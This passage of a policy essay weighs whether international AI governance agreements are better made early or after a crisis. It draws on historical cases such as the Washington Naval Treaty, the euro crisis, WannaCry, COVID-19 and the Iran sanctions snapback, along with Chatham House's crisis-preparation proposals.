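*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the main argument for early agreement. States that do not yet know who will win the AI race have reason to promise to share the gains, but a state that has already won does not. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty a veil of ignorance.

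Suppose that advanced AI will be worth 100 to two rival states together, and that without an agreement the winner will take 90 and the loser 10. Each values a gain at its square root, as in the earlier example of fixed-term treaties. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 40, because the average of √90 and √10 is √40. Both are better off with any division that gives each more than 40, so they have 20 to bargain over. If one state has an 80% chance, the race is worth about 68 to it and 20 to its rival, and the amount left to bargain over falls to about 13. At 95% it is about 4, and once the race is over it is zero. Finke also expects states' incentives to depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state.

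The argument has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the winner keeping its promise after learning that it has won, and no court can make it do so. Second, it works only if the parties themselves feel uncertain. In 1992 nobody could know which euro members would need help, and few would have guessed Ireland. But Germans expected to be the ones paying, and that was enough to rule out a common budget.

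Some agreements also become impossible if governments wait. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may need early rules against secret development, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Inspectors can draw up a reliable list of sites while they are still visible. Once two rivals have each had several years to hide sites, neither will believe the other's list. Governments would also give up fairly little by accepting these rules now, because few data centres are underground yet.

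The last reason for acting early is that governments tend to write worse rules in a hurry. The first Greek programme, for example, included a badly mistaken forecast. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue on similar grounds in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

### The case that agreement follows a shock

The AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that early agreement is close to impossible. After the First World War, the victors kept building battleships against one another for more than three years, although the race was ruining their budgets. They stopped with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to continue and the United States had little need for more ships. On this account, they had good arguments for stopping all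 along but lacked the political incentives until then.

Leicht gives three reasons why the incentives are missing in AI. The United States can regulate its companies at home and wants nothing from other countries on AI that would be worth a concession. Verification would require both great powers to expose models and training methods that they guard as military secrets. Other countries have too little leverage to push them.

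Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips, India and much of the European Union hardly bargained over their places. Leicht takes this as proof that their diplomats had not understood the stakes.

The remaining reason is that AI develops faster than diplomats can negotiate. By the time negotiators settle a deal on deepfakes, their leaders may care about weapons instead, and those leaders have no loyalty to compromises that junior officials made under other priorities. The AI Act nearly failed in this way. It began as a technical law on product safety, and heads of government took an interest only when it was almost finished.

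Leicht therefore expects narrow deals after specific events, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks, the spread of a powerful system to a rogue state or an arms race that becomes too expensive. The danger is that these deals will be rushed, and Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined their experts. Leicht's remedy is to prepare short, modular proposals in advance that leaders can adopt at short notice.

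The naval example supports a weaker conclusion than Leicht draws from it. The rising expense of building ships, rather than a disaster at sea, led governments to agree on the treaty's limits well before the next war. Preparation also mattered. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference with a detailed plan that named the ships each navy should scrap. States have also agreed to limits well before any shock when they had little to lose by restraint, as in the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

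Events in 2026 support both sides. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Then Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose abilities alarmed both capitals, and officials began discussing an emergency channel within weeks, according to the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Leicht was right that it took a shock, but the shock was news about what a model could do, and it came before any great harm. Yang describes the resulting channel as little more than an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

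### Chatham House on preparing for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the London policy institute Chatham House, offers a compromise between the two positions. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that binding rules are close to impossible for now, partly because regulators have so much less money than the companies. They cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest 527 billion dollars in 2026, about 10 billion a week. Britain gave its AI safety institute 100 million pounds for two years. They argue that a serious crisis could change the politics by making inaction more damaging than cooperation, and that governments should prepare now the measures they will want to adopt afterward.

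They support this with three cases. The first is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than two trillion dollars of asset value. Central banks and finance ministries used powers they already had, the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. New rules, known as Basel III, made banks hold more capital. Regulators now also score the largest banks, and a high score automatically brings closer supervision. Wilkinson and colleagues credit this success to four conditions:

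- The crisis hurt all major economies at once.
- Experts understood how it spread.
- Institutions already existed.
- A few officials could act quickly.

They add that poorer countries had little say in the new rules and had to live with them.

The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. A researcher stopped its spread by registering a web address. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response because people trusted its expertise, and the government reformed its emergency planning afterwards. Little changed internationally because no institution had authority over such an attack.

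The third is COVID-19, which killed more than seven million people by official counts and between 19 and 36 million by estimates of excess deaths. It was urgent and global, but governments quarrelled over its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. The most important commitments in the pandemic treaty that followed are vague or non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues treat this as the outcome to avoid in an AI crisis.

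The paper draws three main recommendations from the cases. First, governments should write "off-the-shelf" treaties with a fixed core and optional modules. The model is the Montreal Protocol's Kigali amendment, which American officials had drafted years before the parties adopted it. Second, the treaties should contain pre-agreed red lines, such as AI help in designing biological weapons, that trigger a set response when crossed. Third, AI safety institutes should have formal duties in a crisis, and the money to carry them out, instead of only advising. The paper also recommends shutdown switches, joint investigations, practice exercises and national emergency powers under judicial control. It calls its whole approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement without a crisis.

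The evidence is thin for such a detailed programme. Looking back from existing institutions will usually turn up a crisis, but it does not show how often crises lead to institutions. If eight of the ten most important international bodies followed a disaster, but there were a hundred disasters in the same period, only 8% of disasters would have led to such a body. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disrupted hospitals and airlines around the world and produced no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce the problem by including COVID-19 and mentioning climate change, but three cases cannot show which of four conditions matters. COVID-19 met some of them, since it struck every major power and the World Health Organization already existed. The claim that WannaCry clarified the rules for states is also weak, because UN experts had already agreed in 2015 on the norm against attacking vital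 infrastructure.

The euro offers a better test of whether shared harm makes agreement easier. The crisis of 2008 hurt every large economy, and governments agreed on reforms within two years. The crisis of 2010 began with much the same governments and officials, but it hurt Greece and Ireland far more than Germany, and the members needed over two years to calm it. This suggests that shared harm does make agreement easier, so agreement would probably be harder in shock C, in which six countries suffer and the state that could stop the agent does not.

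### Would those preparations have helped the euro area in 2010?

An off-the-shelf text would have helped most with Greece's debt, by settling in advance when private creditors must take losses. When the French and German leaders announced in October 2010 that future rescues should involve such losses, investors sold the bonds of other weak members. Ireland's ten-year borrowing cost rose from about 6% to more than 8% within a month, though its banks' growing losses also contributed. If the rule had existed in 1999, lenders would have considered it when buying Greek bonds, and Greece might not have been able to borrow as much.

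Preparing a rescue fund in advance would have saved little time. Ministers devised the actual fund, a Luxembourg company, in a weekend, and were delayed because they disagreed about who should pay. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave burden-sharing and enforcement to be settled when governments approve the text. The euro's founders also postponed those questions, and their successors spent most of the crisis on them.

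Red lines would have done little for the euro area, which already had limits on deficits and debt. Spain and Ireland stayed well within those limits before the crisis. A red line helps only if it is based on a measure of the real danger.

An institute with a proper mandate could have made a large difference. In July 2010 a committee of European bank supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Both large Irish banks it tested passed, and Ireland asked for a rescue four months later. The committee had expertise, but it depended on national supervisors for its data and could not order a bank to raise capital. The common supervisor that began work in 2014 has that power. If it had existed in 2007, Ireland would probably have discovered its banks' losses earlier, although someone would still have had to cover them.

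The Chatham House programme might have shortened the Greek crisis by a year or more and given Ireland an earlier warning. It would not have settled whether the central bank could buy bonds without limit, the question that mattered most to Spain and Italy.

### Whether governments use what they have agreed

Governments often ignore mechanisms they set up in calmer times. In June 2008 the EU's finance ministries, central banks and supervisors put into effect a memorandum saying that when a bank operating in several countries needed rescuing, the governments concerned should share the cost fairly. That September Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, began to fail. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed on a joint rescue, but within a week the Dutch government abandoned the agreement and bought the Dutch parts of the bank. The memorandum was not binding, and nobody had the authority to apply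 it.

The first American-Chinese channel on AI also lapsed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024 nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead them lasted past the change of American president. A channel between Bessent and He similarly depends on two people.

The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme contrasts with these. Leicht praises its narrow aim but notes that it did not last. Its drafters expected Russia or China to veto any return of UN sanctions, so they made the sanctions return by default. If a party reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, seven years after the United States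 had left the deal. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their validity. The clause worked as drafted because no reluctant government had to consent a second time, but it did not prevent the war that began five months after the sanctions returned.

Warning channels cannot work by default, because somebody has to receive the message and believe it, so the best substitute is regular practice. The operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have tested it every hour since 1963, often by sending each other passages of literature. An AI channel could carry routine notices of small incidents, so that its operators would be used to exchanging messages before the first serious alert.
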